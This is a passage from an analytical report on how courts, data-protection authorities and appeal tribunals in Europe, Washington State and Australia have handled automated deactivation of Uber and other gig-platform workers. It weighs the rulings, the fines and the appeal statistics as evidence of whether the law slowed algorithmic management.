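After finding that the decisions were solely automated, the court required Uber to give the three drivers information on the factors behind the decisions and their relative weight "at an aggregate level" (ADCU, *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*). Uber objected that this would expose trade secrets and help fraudsters get round its checks, but the judges ruled that a complete refusal was disproportionate. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch legal annotation of the rulings, notes that the companies could protect their secrets by giving partial information.

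Metikoš calls the outcome a partial victory because the court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. In 2020, the Austrian data-protection authority had granted such a request even though the decision was not fully automated. Under the Amsterdam court's reading, a driver whose case receives some real human review loses the right to learn how the software flagged them, even if the flag largely determined the result. The interviewed driver was in roughly this position.

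This gives platforms an incentive to add just enough human involvement to convince a court, since that is the easiest way to escape both the ban and the duty to explain. The worker may benefit from a real conversation, but will go into it knowing less about the accusation. The Platform Work Directive should reduce this problem because it also requires platforms to explain decisions that software only supports.

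### Ola's deductions and Deliveroo's rankings

The drivers also sued Ola, a ride-hailing company whose software could declare a ride invalid and deduct money from the driver's earnings. Ola's own explanation showed that no human intervened before the deduction, so human review was not in dispute. In March 2021, the District Court found that the deductions affected the drivers' contractual rights, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *The providers of ‘Ride Hailing apps’ and their drivers*. Ola could therefore make them automatically only if doing so was necessary for the contract. The court ordered Ola to explain its main assessment criteria, and Gellert and colleagues believed this was the first time any European court had recognised a right to such an explanation.

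The same court found that the drivers had not proved that Ola's other systems, which built earnings profiles, detected irregularities and assigned trips, affected them significantly enough. The Court of Appeal went further in April 2023. According to Biber, its three judgments on Uber and Ola classed deactivation, ride assignment, price calculation, driver ratings and fraud probability scores as automated decisions. Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer, describes the result as a rejection of Uber's reliance on "humans in the loop", whereas Ola had made its deductions without any human involvement.

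On 31 December 2020, a court in Bologna, Italy, ruled against Deliveroo over software that ranked riders by reliability and gave those with better scores earlier access to shifts. The court found the system indirectly discriminatory because it treated riders who missed a shift through illness or a strike the same as those who simply failed to turn up. Deliveroo said that it no longer used the system. The ruling concerned the effects of the ranking rather than the absence of human review, and a person who applied the same criteria by hand could have broken the same law. The case shows that anti-discrimination law can restrict algorithmic management, but it provides no evidence about whether requiring human review slows it.

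### Six months later, no explanation

In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had still not given two of the drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal, the information they were owed under the Court of Appeal's order. By then Uber owed them €584,000 in penalty payments, and the total was growing by €4,000 a day. At that rate, €584,000 corresponds to 146 days of non-compliance.

According to the union's account of the judgment, Uber had given the drivers more detail about its human review, which the Court of Appeal had already dismissed as largely symbolic, but nothing useful about the profiling or the factors behind the decisions. Uber also argued again that humans had made the decisions. The judge, R.A. Dudok van Heel, rejected this attempt to reopen the case and wrote that Uber might be withholding information deliberately to protect its business model. She refused to cap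 the penalties, reasoning that they could give Uber "sufficient incentive" to comply.

The account comes from the winning side, although Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* includes the same quotations from the judge. The article's headline is slightly misleading, because Uber owed the money to two individuals as a penalty for not obeying an order to explain itself, not as a fine for using software to dismiss drivers. Uber could have stopped the payments by disclosing the information, without changing how it deactivated anyone.

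Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), an entry in the EU agency's database of platform cases, lists the October ruling as its only update and mentions no further appeal. In January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in another long-running Uber case, about whether drivers are employees or self-employed (Eurofound, 2026), but did not revisit the test for human involvement.

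### How much the rulings slowed Uber down

The two deactivation cases involved about ten drivers. Uber had some 70,000 in the UK alone at the time, according to ITV News. A union selected and supported the claimants, and it had reason to choose people with strong cases. The judgments therefore cannot show what share of deactivations received only token review. The interview with the fourth driver suggests that practice varied.

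Although there were few claimants, the rulings are informative about Uber's general procedure because Uber presented the two-employee check as its normal way of handling fraud flags. Uber also had a strong interest in producing its best evidence, yet it produced no records showing that reviewers often rejected flags or called drivers. This does not prove that such reviews were rare, but it makes Uber's general assurance about human involvement less convincing.

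The timing of these cases suggests that the law did not delay automation. Article 22 had applied since May 2018, and Uber was deactivating drivers with the help of this software before the union went to court in October 2020. The appeal judgment came two and a half years later. If a company can breach a rule for years before losing in court, the rule is unlikely to delay a product launch unless the company fears the eventual penalty.

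The evidence that law adds cost is somewhat stronger. Uber had to defend several cases, and the 2023 penalties grew daily. The court's test could also make deactivation more expensive if platforms respond by interviewing drivers and recording what reviewers considered. No ruling shows that Uber made this change across its workforce. Even if it did interview drivers before permanent deactivation, the software could still temporarily block their accounts first, as in the process Uber described, and they would be out of work while waiting for the call.

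The evidence that courts ended a practice or corrected its errors is weaker. The 2021 default judgment ordered reinstatement, but the result is uncertain. The reported orders from 2023 gave drivers information they could use to challenge a decision, but did not restore their accounts. The courts found that Uber's decision-making had been unlawful, but did not establish that the three drivers were innocent of fraud.

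A newer collective action against Uber could have larger consequences, although it does not target deactivation. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of the writ, accuses Uber of breaching Article 22 by letting software set drivers' pay and allocate rides without human intervention. The case covers drivers in seven countries who have worked through the app since December 2020. The foundation behind it wants the practices stopped and the drivers compensated. Its economic experts estimate that 48 per cent of drivers in their Dutch data came to earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year, but these figures are preliminary and come from one side of the dispute. A company can interview a driver before permanently closing an account, but it could hardly ask an employee to consider every fare. If the foundation wins and no exception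 applies, Uber would therefore have to change how the app works.

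## Fines by data-protection authorities

A driver who sues a platform can win an explanation or perhaps get an account back, but a data-protection authority can investigate how the company treats its whole workforce and fine it. Authorities in the Netherlands and Italy have fined platforms for leaving humans out of automated decisions. The Dutch authority imposed by far the largest of these fines, €824,990,000, on Uber in August 2026, about four years after the last incident it investigated.

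### The Dutch fine on Uber

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French data-protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint covered the information Uber gave drivers, its transfers of their data outside the EU and its automated decisions to disconnect them. Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, took over the case and worked with the CNIL. The Dutch investigation began in April 2021, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's account of the data transfers.

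The authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers' accounts if it suspected fraud or if customers rated the drivers too low, and closed the accounts permanently if the low ratings persisted. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters story based on the decision, that the suspected frauds included taking unnecessary detours to inflate fares and accepting trips without intending to complete them. According to the CNIL's summary, the authority classed all these deactivations as automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention". It also found that Uber had told drivers too little about them, which breached Article 13 of the GDPR, on the information a company must give people when it collects their data.

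The Amsterdam rulings concerned permanent deactivation for fraud, where Uber said that a team in Kraków made the final decision. The authority looked at an earlier step, the temporary block, and found that no employee was involved. The two accounts are compatible, because software could suspend a driver in seconds and a person could decide later whether to make the suspension permanent.

The authority also treated temporary blocks as serious enough for Article 22 to apply, because a blocked driver cannot take rides or earn. Uber says its fraud suspensions were usually brief. If the courts uphold the authority's view, platforms will find it much harder to argue that a short suspension is too minor to need a human decision. This matters in practice because temporary blocking is the step where platforms benefit most from speed and have most reason to rely on software.

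### How large the fine is

The authority calculated the fine from Uber's 2025 turnover, which it put at about €44.5 billion. PPC Land, a trade publication on digital advertising, calculates that the fine equals about 1.85 per cent of that turnover, or 46 per cent of the legal maximum of roughly €1.78 billion. Only one GDPR fine has been larger, the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023 for transferring European users' data to the United States.

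Uber can afford the fine, which is about $966 million at the August exchange rate. The company made an operating profit of $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026). The fine is just over two thirds of that profit, a loss that would still get any board's attention.

The authority fined Uber for poor information as well as for leaving out human review, so only part of the sum relates to human review. PPC Land notes that the published summary does not divide the amount between the two breaches. The authority has also not published how many drivers were affected.

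### Uber's defence

Uber rejects the decision and has appealed. According to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), Uber told the Associated Press that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", and that its current practice includes human reviews and a chance for drivers to appeal. The authority accepts that the violations have stopped, but the description of current practice is Uber's own assurance. Uber gave an Amsterdam court a similar assurance in 2021, and the appeal judges later found it insufficient for three of four drivers.

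The authority found that software sometimes closed the accounts of drivers with low ratings, but Uber told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivation. Gore-Langton reports a weaker denial, that Uber no longer closed accounts through automated systems alone, which would imply that it once did. Sterling's Reuters report is closer to the source, since Gore-Langton's article draws on what Uber told Reuters. An appeal court could settle the matter by requesting individual drivers' files and checking whether an employee made a decision in each case.

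Uber also argues that the fine is disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It says that it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low customer ratings in 2021. Sterling's report gives this figure from Uber, and nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed it. It covers only one of the five years and one of the two grounds, and it excludes temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, which may well have been far more common. Dividing the fine by 126 gives about €6.5 million per driver but leaves out most of the conduct that the authority penalised.

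If the figure is accurate, human review would have cost Uber little. Suppose an employee costs €30 an hour and spends an hour on each low-rating case. Reviewing 126 drivers would then cost €3,780 a year, which is less than many drivers earn in two months. If the authority is right that Uber sometimes removed drivers without a careful human decision first, the cost of reviewers cannot be the reason. More likely, nobody at the company thought the rule important enough to add the step, or lawyers believed that an exception applied.

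### Uber's other Dutch fines

The Dutch data-protection authority has fined Uber four times, but only the 2026 decision is evidence about human review. News reports often list the fines together.

The first fine, €600,000 in 2018, was for reporting a data breach too late. The second and third grew out of the same French complaint as the 2026 fine, so they are easy to confuse with it. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023) fined the company €10 million for failures of transparency. Uber had offered drivers some guidance only in English and had answered requests for personal data in a form that was not easily accessible. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot oplegging bestuurlijke boete* (2024) imposed the €290 million fine for transferring drivers' data to the United States in breach of Article 44 of the GDPR. A company could commit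 either breach even if a person decided every deactivation, and it could correct both without hiring reviewers.

The three fines that followed the French complaint total about €1.125 billion, but €300 million of that is unrelated to whether a human or software makes the deactivation decision. Adding the fines together would therefore exaggerate how much authorities have punished automated deactivation.

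### Two fines on the same Italian company

In June 2021 the Italian data-protection authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho, the company that runs Glovo's delivery service in Italy, €2.6 million. Foodinho's software assigned orders to about 19,000 riders and gave each rider an "excellence" score, which determined who could book shifts first. The Garante found that the system could shut some riders out of work, and that Foodinho had given riders no proper way to obtain human intervention, give their side or contest the result.

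Those are the safeguards that Article 22 requires when an exception permits an automated decision. The Italian case was therefore mainly about human review after a decision, whereas the Dutch authority objected that no human had acted beforehand. The Garante ordered Foodinho to correct these failings, check that its scores were accurate and prevent discrimination through customer feedback. It gave the company 60 days to begin and another 90 to finish changing its algorithms. In July 2021 the Garante fined Deliveroo's Italian company €2.5 million and made similar criticisms of the software that managed about 8,000 riders.

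The Garante opened a new inquiry into Foodinho after press reports that the platform had disconnected the account of a rider who had died in a road accident while making a delivery. In November 2024 it fined the company €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders. It found that the excellence score and the assignment of orders still lacked the safeguards of human intervention and a right to contest. When Foodinho blocked an account, it sent a standard automatic message that did not correctly explain how the rider could challenge the decision. The Garante ordered the company to rewrite those messages and banned it from further processing riders' biometric data, which it had used for face recognition.

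More than three years after the first order, the authority found the same type of failing in the same scoring system. Of all the fines, this case gives the clearest evidence that a penalty and an order to change may not be enough. One company's record cannot establish how platforms usually respond, and Foodinho may have changed other parts of its software in the meantime. But the first order was direct, and it did not secure the safeguard most relevant to human review.

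The size of the fines may help explain why. Foodinho's first fine comes to about €137 per rider, and its second, for failing again, to about €143. The 2026 Dutch fine is much larger per worker. *Uber fined €10 million for infringement of privacy regulations*, the Dutch authority's press release on the earlier fine, put Uber's European workforce at about 120,000 drivers at the time of those infringements. On that number, the 2026 fine comes to almost €6,900 per driver.

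### What a fine is worth as a deterrent

A company deciding whether to obey a rule does not face the full amount of a possible fine. It faces the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, and reduced further because payment lies years ahead. In symbols, the expected penalty is

p × F ÷ (1 + r)^t

where p is the probability of a fine that survives appeal, F is its amount, r is the yearly rate at which the company discounts future money, and t is the number of years until it pays.

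Delay alone can reduce the present value of a payment by more than half. If a platform the size of Uber in Europe decided in 2018 to let software suspend drivers and had to pay €825 million in 2028, that payment would be worth about €382 million in 2018 at a discount rate of 8 per cent.

The probability of a fine is much harder to estimate. According to official statistics cited by PPC Land, the Dutch authority imposed a fine in 0.03 per cent of its cases between 2018 and 2023. Enforcement Tracker, a public database of GDPR penalties, lists 43 Dutch fines out of more than 3,000. Multiplying €382 million by 0.03 per cent gives an expected penalty of around €115,000. That is surely too low for Uber, because most cases are small, and a famous company facing a collective complaint from a human rights organisation is far more likely to be fined than an average company. Still, a manager in 2018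 could reasonably have thought the risk was remote.

For comparison, if the software flags each of 120,000 drivers once a year and a reviewer costs €30 an hour, a twenty-minute review costs €10. Reviewing every flag then costs €1.2 million a year, or €6 million over the five years from 2018 to 2022. A ten-second review costs about eight cents, which comes to €50,000 for all the flags over the same five years. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration, and the review costs are not discounted, for simplicity.

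| Policy | Cost of review over five years | Assumed chance of a fine | Expected penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software decides alone | €0 | 10% | €38.2 million | €38.2 million |
| Ten-second review | €0.05 million | 2% | €7.6 million | €7.7 million |
| Twenty-minute review | €6 million | 1% | €3.8 million | €9.8 million |

On these assumptions, leaving everything to the software is by far the worst choice, so a fine of this size gives a platform a reason to put a person in the process. But the cheapest choice is a token ten-second check, which removes most of the legal risk for almost nothing. A careful review costs nearly €6 million more and removes only a little of the remaining risk.

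The ranking depends on how much more likely an authority is to fine a platform for token review than for careful review. With a fine of €825 million, careful review pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a fine by more than about 1.6 percentage points. If the authority caught token reviewers 5 per cent of the time instead of 2, the ten-second policy would cost about €19 million in total, and careful review would be much cheaper. With a fine of €100 million, careful review would have to lower the risk by about 13 points to pay for itself. The second Foodinho fine was €5 million for 35,000 riders. At that level, the same review would cost €1.75 million over five years and would have to lower the risk by 35 points, even with no discount for delay.

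How well authorities detect token review therefore matters at least as much as how large their fines are. The Dutch case gives little evidence that they can detect it, because the authority found that no human took part at all, which is the easiest breach to prove and to fix. The authority's guidance says that rubber-stamping does not count as human intervention, but it did not need to apply that test to Uber's temporary blocks. If a platform's employees had confirmed each flag within seconds, the authority would have had to examine case by case how they worked.

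The same arithmetic suggests that platforms will rarely respond by automating less. Dropping a flag saves eight cents under token review and €10 under careful review. If half of all flags are right and each real fraud costs the platform €50, the average flag is worth €25. That is more than the €10 review, so the platform will pay for it and drop only its weakest flags. Drivers would benefit, because those flags are presumably the most likely to hit honest people, but the software would still monitor everyone and propose most of the same suspensions.

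The calculation leaves out some costs. A platform that waits for a human must leave a suspected fraudster active in the meantime, and it needs reviewers at night and at weekends. For a serious allegation, the wait could cost far more than the reviewer's wages. But a careful reviewer also keeps the platform from losing good drivers, and a platform that breaks the law risks claims for damages as well as a fine. Paul-Olivier Dehaye, founder of the Swiss digital-rights group PersonalData.io, told Reuters that the group is preparing a class action to seek compensation for Uber's drivers.

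Uber's own expectations are unknown. In *Note 14* to its 2025 accounts, published before the fine, the company recorded liabilities of $2.1 billion for all legal, regulatory and non-income tax matters in which it thought a loss was probable and could estimate it. It listed data and privacy claims among many other disputes and did not single out the Dutch investigation. It also wrote that it did not expect its outstanding legal matters to have a material adverse effect on its business. Uber made these statements long after the conduct ended, so they cannot explain its choices in 2018, but they suggest that a company of this size treats such risks as an ordinary cost.

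The 2026 fine may lead other platforms to reassess their own risk, because it shows that an authority is willing to impose a penalty of this size under Article 22. However, the European Commission has proposed an amendment to the article that, according to PPC Land, would let a company make a decision by software alone even where a human could have made it. If legislators adopt that text, a similar GDPR fine would be less likely, although the Platform Work Directive would still require a human to make any decision to suspend a worker.

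### Whether the fines ended the practice

Uber had already stopped before the 2026 fine, so the fine did not cause it to stop. The fines of €10 million in December 2023 and €290 million in July 2024 also came too late, and they concerned other matters. If the Dutch authority influenced the change, it must have done so earlier, by investigating.

The dates are consistent with that explanation. The French complaint arrived in 2020, the Dutch authority began its investigation in April 2021, and the incidents in the case run to 2022. Uber also seems to have changed its conduct under investigation in the case that led to the €10 million fine. When the authority announced that fine, it noted that the company had already taken steps to improve. Companies have good reason to correct a breach early, because its duration is one of the factors authorities weigh when they set a fine.

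Other explanations fit the same dates. British drivers had taken Uber to court in Amsterdam in October 2020, so the company's lawyers were already defending its deactivation process before the Dutch authority began work. Uber may also have found that automatic suspensions annoyed too many good drivers when it needed them. And 2022 may be only the last year the authority's evidence covers, not the year Uber stopped. The European Data Protection Board reports that Uber has stopped but gives no date. Internal messages from 2021 and 2022 about why Uber changed its process would be the best evidence, but none are publicly known.

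The case moderately supports the view that institutions helped to end a practice, and the investigation is a more likely cause than the penalty. It gives almost no support to the view that institutions delayed the practice. The authority dates the violations from 2018, the year Article 22 began to apply, and the prospect of a fine of up to 4 per cent of turnover did not prevent them.

The new €825 million fine has not yet cost Uber that amount. The company is contesting it, along with the 2023 and 2024 fines, and *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver deactivations* (Newman, 2026) reports that the appeals could take several years. Large GDPR fines are often reduced or annulled after they are announced. A Luxembourg court sent Amazon's €746 million fine back to the regulator, and an analysis cited by PPC Land found that close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in announced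 fines had been annulled or was under challenge by May 2026, though the pending challenges may fail.

The outcome of the appeal matters less to the drivers than to Uber, because the authority's fine does not compensate anyone for a week without work or reopen an account that software closed in 2019. Drivers who want compensation or reinstatement will have to bring their own claims, and those who lost access at the start of the period have already waited about eight years.

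## Deactivation appeals decided outside the platform

In Washington State and Australia, someone outside the platform can hear a deactivated driver's case and order the platform to restore the account and pay for lost work. Under the Platform Work Directive, the platform reviews its own decision. Uber operates under all of these rules and in many places without them, so outside appeals come closest to allowing a comparison between legal regimes.

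### Seattle's ordinance and Washington's state law

Seattle passed the first US law that let ride-hailing drivers challenge a deactivation through arbitration. In its *Transportation Network Company Driver Deactivation Rights Ordinance*, the City Council argued that drivers with some job security stay longer and gain experience, which makes rides safer. The ordinance dates from 2020 and took effect in July 2021. In 2022, a state law, House Bill 2076, extended similar rights to drivers across Washington, and it replaced Seattle's system for deactivations from January 2023.

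*FareShare* (Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes how an appeal works under the state law. The platform must tell the driver about the deactivation and explain how to contact a resource centre run by a union called Drivers Union. A union representative interviews the driver for up to an hour, often in the driver's own language, and collects messages, earnings records and other evidence. The union's lawyers then ask the company for its reasons and try to settle. If that fails, a panel decides whether the company had just cause, a standard that US workers usually get only through a union contract. The panel includes a neutral member whom both sides accept, and its decision is binding.

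The panel can award back pay. The union takes the driver's average daily earnings over the 84 days before the deactivation and multiplies that by the number of days without access. A driver who earned $8,400 over those 84 days would average $100 a day, so a 100-day block would be worth $10,000, plus interest at 12 per cent. Seattle's rules also set a fallback of $200 a day for cases where the platform neither supplied earnings data nor accepted the driver's data.

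Drivers can appeal only if they have been blocked for at least three consecutive days, according to the state labour department's *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections*. GeekWire's *Uber inks first-in-the-nation deal with Washington state for driver appeal process* reports that Uber's agreement under the law covers about 35,000 drivers but excludes deactivations for assault, harassment, discrimination, drink or drug driving, and fraud. Suspected fraud was the ground for deactivation in the Amsterdam appeal and one of the two grounds in the Dutch fine. Washington's system therefore apparently offers no outside appeal in the kind of case where European institutions found that Uber had left decisions to software.

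### Where the 80 per cent figure comes from

Nagaraj Rao and colleagues report that 80 per cent of drivers who qualified for representation had their deactivations overturned between July 2021 and December 2023. Elsewhere in the paper they write that platforms overturn 80 per cent of deactivations on appeal, a broader claim because it omits the condition about representation.

The original figure comes from *Deactivation with and without Representation* (Schwartz, Weber and Brown, 2023), a University of Washington study of about 1,400 cases from Seattle's resolution centre. The study also drew on a survey of 134 drivers and focus groups with 16. Its data end in January 2023, so the later end date in the FareShare paper appears to be a mistake. The 80 per cent figure therefore reflects almost entirely the city's system and is weak evidence about the state law that replaced it.

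The case files are the most valuable part of the study, because earlier research on deactivation relied mainly on drivers' own accounts. *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023) reports that over half of the cases concerned "minor" problems, such as an expired licence, a scanned document where the company wanted the original, or a false result in an automated background check. About 44 per cent concerned passenger or vehicle safety. Companies deactivated white drivers and drivers of colour at similar rates, but drivers of colour got their accounts back more often. The researchers inferred that companies were deactivating drivers of colour more often for problems that could be resolved.

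The study offers much weaker evidence about drivers without representation. According to Drivers Union's *UW study* (2023), 80 per cent of surveyed drivers said they could reach a helpful person at the centre, while 23 per cent strongly agreed that they could work with Uber and Lyft to resolve an unjust deactivation. These answers describe drivers' experiences of the two routes, on different scales, and do not give a reversal rate for drivers who dealt with the companies alone. Lyft objected that the researchers had looked only at the centre's cases and ignored other ways to request a review. The objection is fair, because if Lyft's support staff would have restored many of the same accounts anyway, representation achieved less than the 80 per cent suggests.

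Even drivers who won their appeals waited a median of 111 days to get their accounts back. Anwar Abdella, who had driven for Uber for almost ten years, said that two drunk passengers attacked him in September 2022 after one of them vomited in his car. The police dropped the matter, but Uber had already deactivated him. He told Yoon-Hendricks that, with the centre's help, he got a response from Uber only in March 2023 and got his account back that August. He still could not offer rides until his new documents cleared.

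Union staff told Nagaraj Rao and colleagues that the two laws together had put more than 1,400 drivers back to work and brought them about $3.5 million. (The university's study has a similar number of cases, but that number includes drivers who lost.) That is about $2,500 per reactivated driver, or twelve and a half days at the $200 fallback rate. Many drivers probably earned less than $200 a day, and some accepted reactivation without any payment. But the median wait was 111 days, so most drivers probably recovered only a small part of what they had lost.

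The union has to calculate those losses. A driver locked out of the app often cannot open the earnings screens that would support a claim. Staff used to photograph twelve weeks of earnings on the driver's phone and type the numbers into a spreadsheet, which took two to three hours per report. FareShare, the tool the researchers built, collects the trip data through an outside data provider and produces the report in about two minutes. Drivers opened 178 accounts during a three-month trial that began in December 2024, although security warnings from the platforms frightened some of them. The trial did not test whether faster reports led to more reactivations.

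### What a reversal rate leaves unknown

A reversal rate covers only the deactivations that workers appeal, so it can't establish what share of all deactivations are wrong. Suppose a platform deactivates 1,000 workers, 100 of them appeal, and 80 win, for a reversal rate of 80 per cent. If every appeal was decided correctly, 80 of those 100 deactivations were wrong. The other 900 could all have been right or all wrong, so the share of all deactivations that were wrong lies anywhere between 8 and 98 per cent.

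If a share *a* of deactivated workers appeals and a share *r* of those appeals succeeds, the share of deactivations that were wrongful is at least *a* × *r* and at most *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*). The gap between these bounds is the share of workers who did not appeal, so it narrows only when more workers appeal, however accurate the tribunal is. The table holds *r* at 80 per cent.

| Appeals per 1,000 deactivations | Successful appeals | Lowest wrongful share | Highest wrongful share |
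|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 8% | 98% |
| 500 | 400 | 40% | 90% |
| 900 | 720 | 72% | 82% |

Workers who appeal are not a random sample, and the direction of the resulting bias is hard to predict. People who know they did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal, and a union may turn away weak cases, so the reversal rate probably overstates the error rate among everyone else. But many drivers with good cases may give up because they speak little English, have found other work or do not know that they can appeal. Drivers Union wrote in its *2021 Annual Narrative Report* that rights alone have little impact without a system to help drivers use them.

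The reported success rate of appeals can depend heavily on which cases are counted, as two sets of figures from New York City show. The Independent Drivers Guild, which represents ride-hailing drivers, said that its process had reinstated more than 4,000 drivers in a year, or 90 per cent of the cases it opened. In a survey by the Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund, 95 per cent of the 154 Uber drivers who had appealed were still deactivated. Documented's *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft’s ‘Unfair’ Driver Deactivation Practices* gives both figures, along with the guild's suggestion that fraud may have affected the survey. The figures could both be roughly right, because the guild counted only the cases it opened, and drivers who are back at work have less reason to answer a survey about deactivation.

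Drivers who win an appeal may also not stay reinstated for long. Bhairavi Desai of the New York Taxi Workers Alliance testified that some reactivations last only a couple of days before the company deactivates the driver again (transcript in citymeetings.nyc's *Extent of driver deactivations and reactivation challenges*, 2024). A count of reinstatements would include such a case as a success, perhaps more than once.

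### Australia's Fair Work Commission

Deactivated workers in Australia can take their claims to the Fair Work Commission, a public tribunal that also hears unfair dismissal claims from employees. A 2024 law extended protection to "employee-like" workers on digital platforms from 26 August 2024. To qualify, a worker must have worked regularly through the platform for at least six months. HCAMag's *Fair Work rejects Uber Eats driver’s unfair deactivation claim* reports that Kutay Dugan, an Uber Eats courier, lost on that ground in December 2025.

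The Commission judges cases partly against the Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code. In an ordinary performance case, the platform warns the worker, sends a preliminary notice and considers the worker's reply before sending a final notice. The worker can therefore respond before being deactivated, whereas Washington's appeal comes afterwards. If the deactivation was unfair, the Commission can order the platform to reactivate the worker and restore lost pay.

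Official figures on deactivation appeals are poor. The Fair Work Commission's *Report to the Fair Work Ombudsman Oct-Dec 2025* counts 4,841 unfair dismissal applications in the quarter but has no line for unfair deactivation. File numbers give a rough estimate. The Commission gave number 384 to driver Rehman's application on 30 December 2025, which suggests just under 400 applications that year. Uber alone has tens of thousands of drivers in Australia, according to Ittimani (2026), in *Uber driver Michael was assaulted by passengers*.

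Many of the published decisions favour the worker, but they do not show how often deactivations are reversed, because platforms settle some cases before a hearing. Rehman lost his account on 15 December after a background check, and Uber restored it 67 days later without contesting the claim. Michael Kaine, who leads the Transport Workers' Union, wrote in Owner Driver in 2025 that dozens of drivers had got their accounts back before any hearing. If platforms concede their weakest cases early, the decided cases will make them look more careful than they are.

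Contested claims take months. The Fair Work Commission decided *Mohammad Shareef Hotak v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025) 152 days after Hotak applied on 24 April 2025. A driver named Al Hussein waited 121 days for a decision from the Fair Work Commission (2025). By comparison, unfair dismissal cases that ended in a judgment in late 2025 took an average of 110.5 days.

Hotak's case also settled whether the Commission can still act after a platform restores an account. Uber restored his in mid-May and argued that the Commission had lost its power to act. A three-member panel, called a Full Bench, disagreed and ordered reactivation on the same terms as before, with his period of work treated as unbroken. If that period were not treated as unbroken, the panel reasoned in a passage quoted by HR Leader, Uber could deactivate him again before he had "reacquired the statutory protection". The order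 therefore guards against the kind of repeated deactivation that Desai described in New York.

### The courier with an 85.7 per cent rating

The most informative ruling on human review concerns Umair Ayyub, a courier in Canberra with more than 5,800 Uber Eats deliveries. According to HCAMag's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work*, Uber Eats expected couriers to keep a satisfaction rating of 85 per cent, based on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from customers and merchants. Only 7.2 per cent of deliveries received any rating. At that rate, 100 ratings represent about 1,400 deliveries, so the 20 negative ratings that put Ayyub's account at risk came from a very small share of his work. Nine of the 20 included no explanation.

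Software warned Ayyub and then issued the preliminary notice. The Full Bench found that "no human is involved in any decision-making" up to that point. Employees in the Philippines or India then assessed his reply, but they could consider only five matters. They could not take into account his explanation that parking was difficult, traffic was heavy and apartment buildings were hard to deliver to, because none of these was among the five.

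Uber Eats also required 85 per cent across the last ten rated deliveries, which means nine out of ten, because eight would be only 80 per cent. It had not told couriers how it combined this test with a running score. After his final warning, Ayyub's rating rose to 85.7 per cent, but older ratings kept the running score below the threshold. Uber Eats decided to deactivate him on 3 June 2025 and took five weeks to tell him.

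Ayyub lost his first hearing in January 2026 but won on appeal in April. The Full Bench held that the Code obliges the platform to weigh up what matters in each case, and that this task calls for "a human actor". The tribunal established that human reviewers existed but that the company's own rules kept them from considering most of what Ayyub had told them. This is clearer evidence of token review than the Amsterdam rulings provide, where Uber failed to show what its reviewers had contributed.

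Representation seems to have mattered here too. The Commission had accepted the 85 per cent threshold in two earlier cases in which couriers represented themselves. Ayyub had a union and a barrister, who raised arguments the Commission had not previously considered.

### When the driver wins on procedure

A reversal does not prove that the driver did nothing wrong. *Remuneration and reactivation for driver after Uber failed to handle misconduct complaints* (McNamara, 2026) describes a driver with more than 15 safety and conduct complaints who got his account back because Uber had not followed the Code. The lower limit given earlier was calculated as if every successful appeal had corrected a wrongful deactivation. If 20 of the 80 successful drivers had deserved removal and won on procedure alone, that limit would fall from 8 to 6 per cent.

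Uber argues that such rulings put passengers at risk, and after one Commission decision it raised its concerns with Victoria's transport safety regulator (So, 2026, *Uber claims gig worker laws are jeopardising passenger safety*). The risk is real if the complaints were true, but Uber can largely avoid it by following the procedure. It did so with a driver named Anwar, after four riders complained of rude and aggressive behaviour. Uber sent a preliminary notice and considered the driver's reply before removing Anwar in September 2025. The Commission rejected Anwar's claim, a Full Bench refused permission to appeal, and the Federal Court dismissed a further challenge in November 2026 (Australasian Lawyer, 2026, *Federal Court dismisses Uber driver’s challenge to deactivation*). Anwar had prepared the submissions with a large language model, and the court blamed the model for the misconceptions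 in them.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' draft review, *Closing Loopholes* (2026), concluded that it was too early to fully assess all of the 2024 reforms. It recommended that the rules for employee-like workers be reviewed again and that the government monitor whether the Commission has enough resources for its new work.

### Newer laws in Seattle, Colorado and New York

Seattle's App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance has covered delivery workers and other app-based workers outside ride-hailing since January 2025. The worker first appeals to the company and can sue once it responds or after 14 days, whichever comes first. Uber and Instacart, a grocery-delivery company, tried to block the ordinance, but a federal appeals court ruled against them in March 2026, and it remains in force (Seattle Office of Labor Standards, *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights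 Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge*, 2026). Uber and Lyft had supported HB 2076, but that law also dealt with pay and benefits, so their support is weak evidence of what they expected its appeals to cost.

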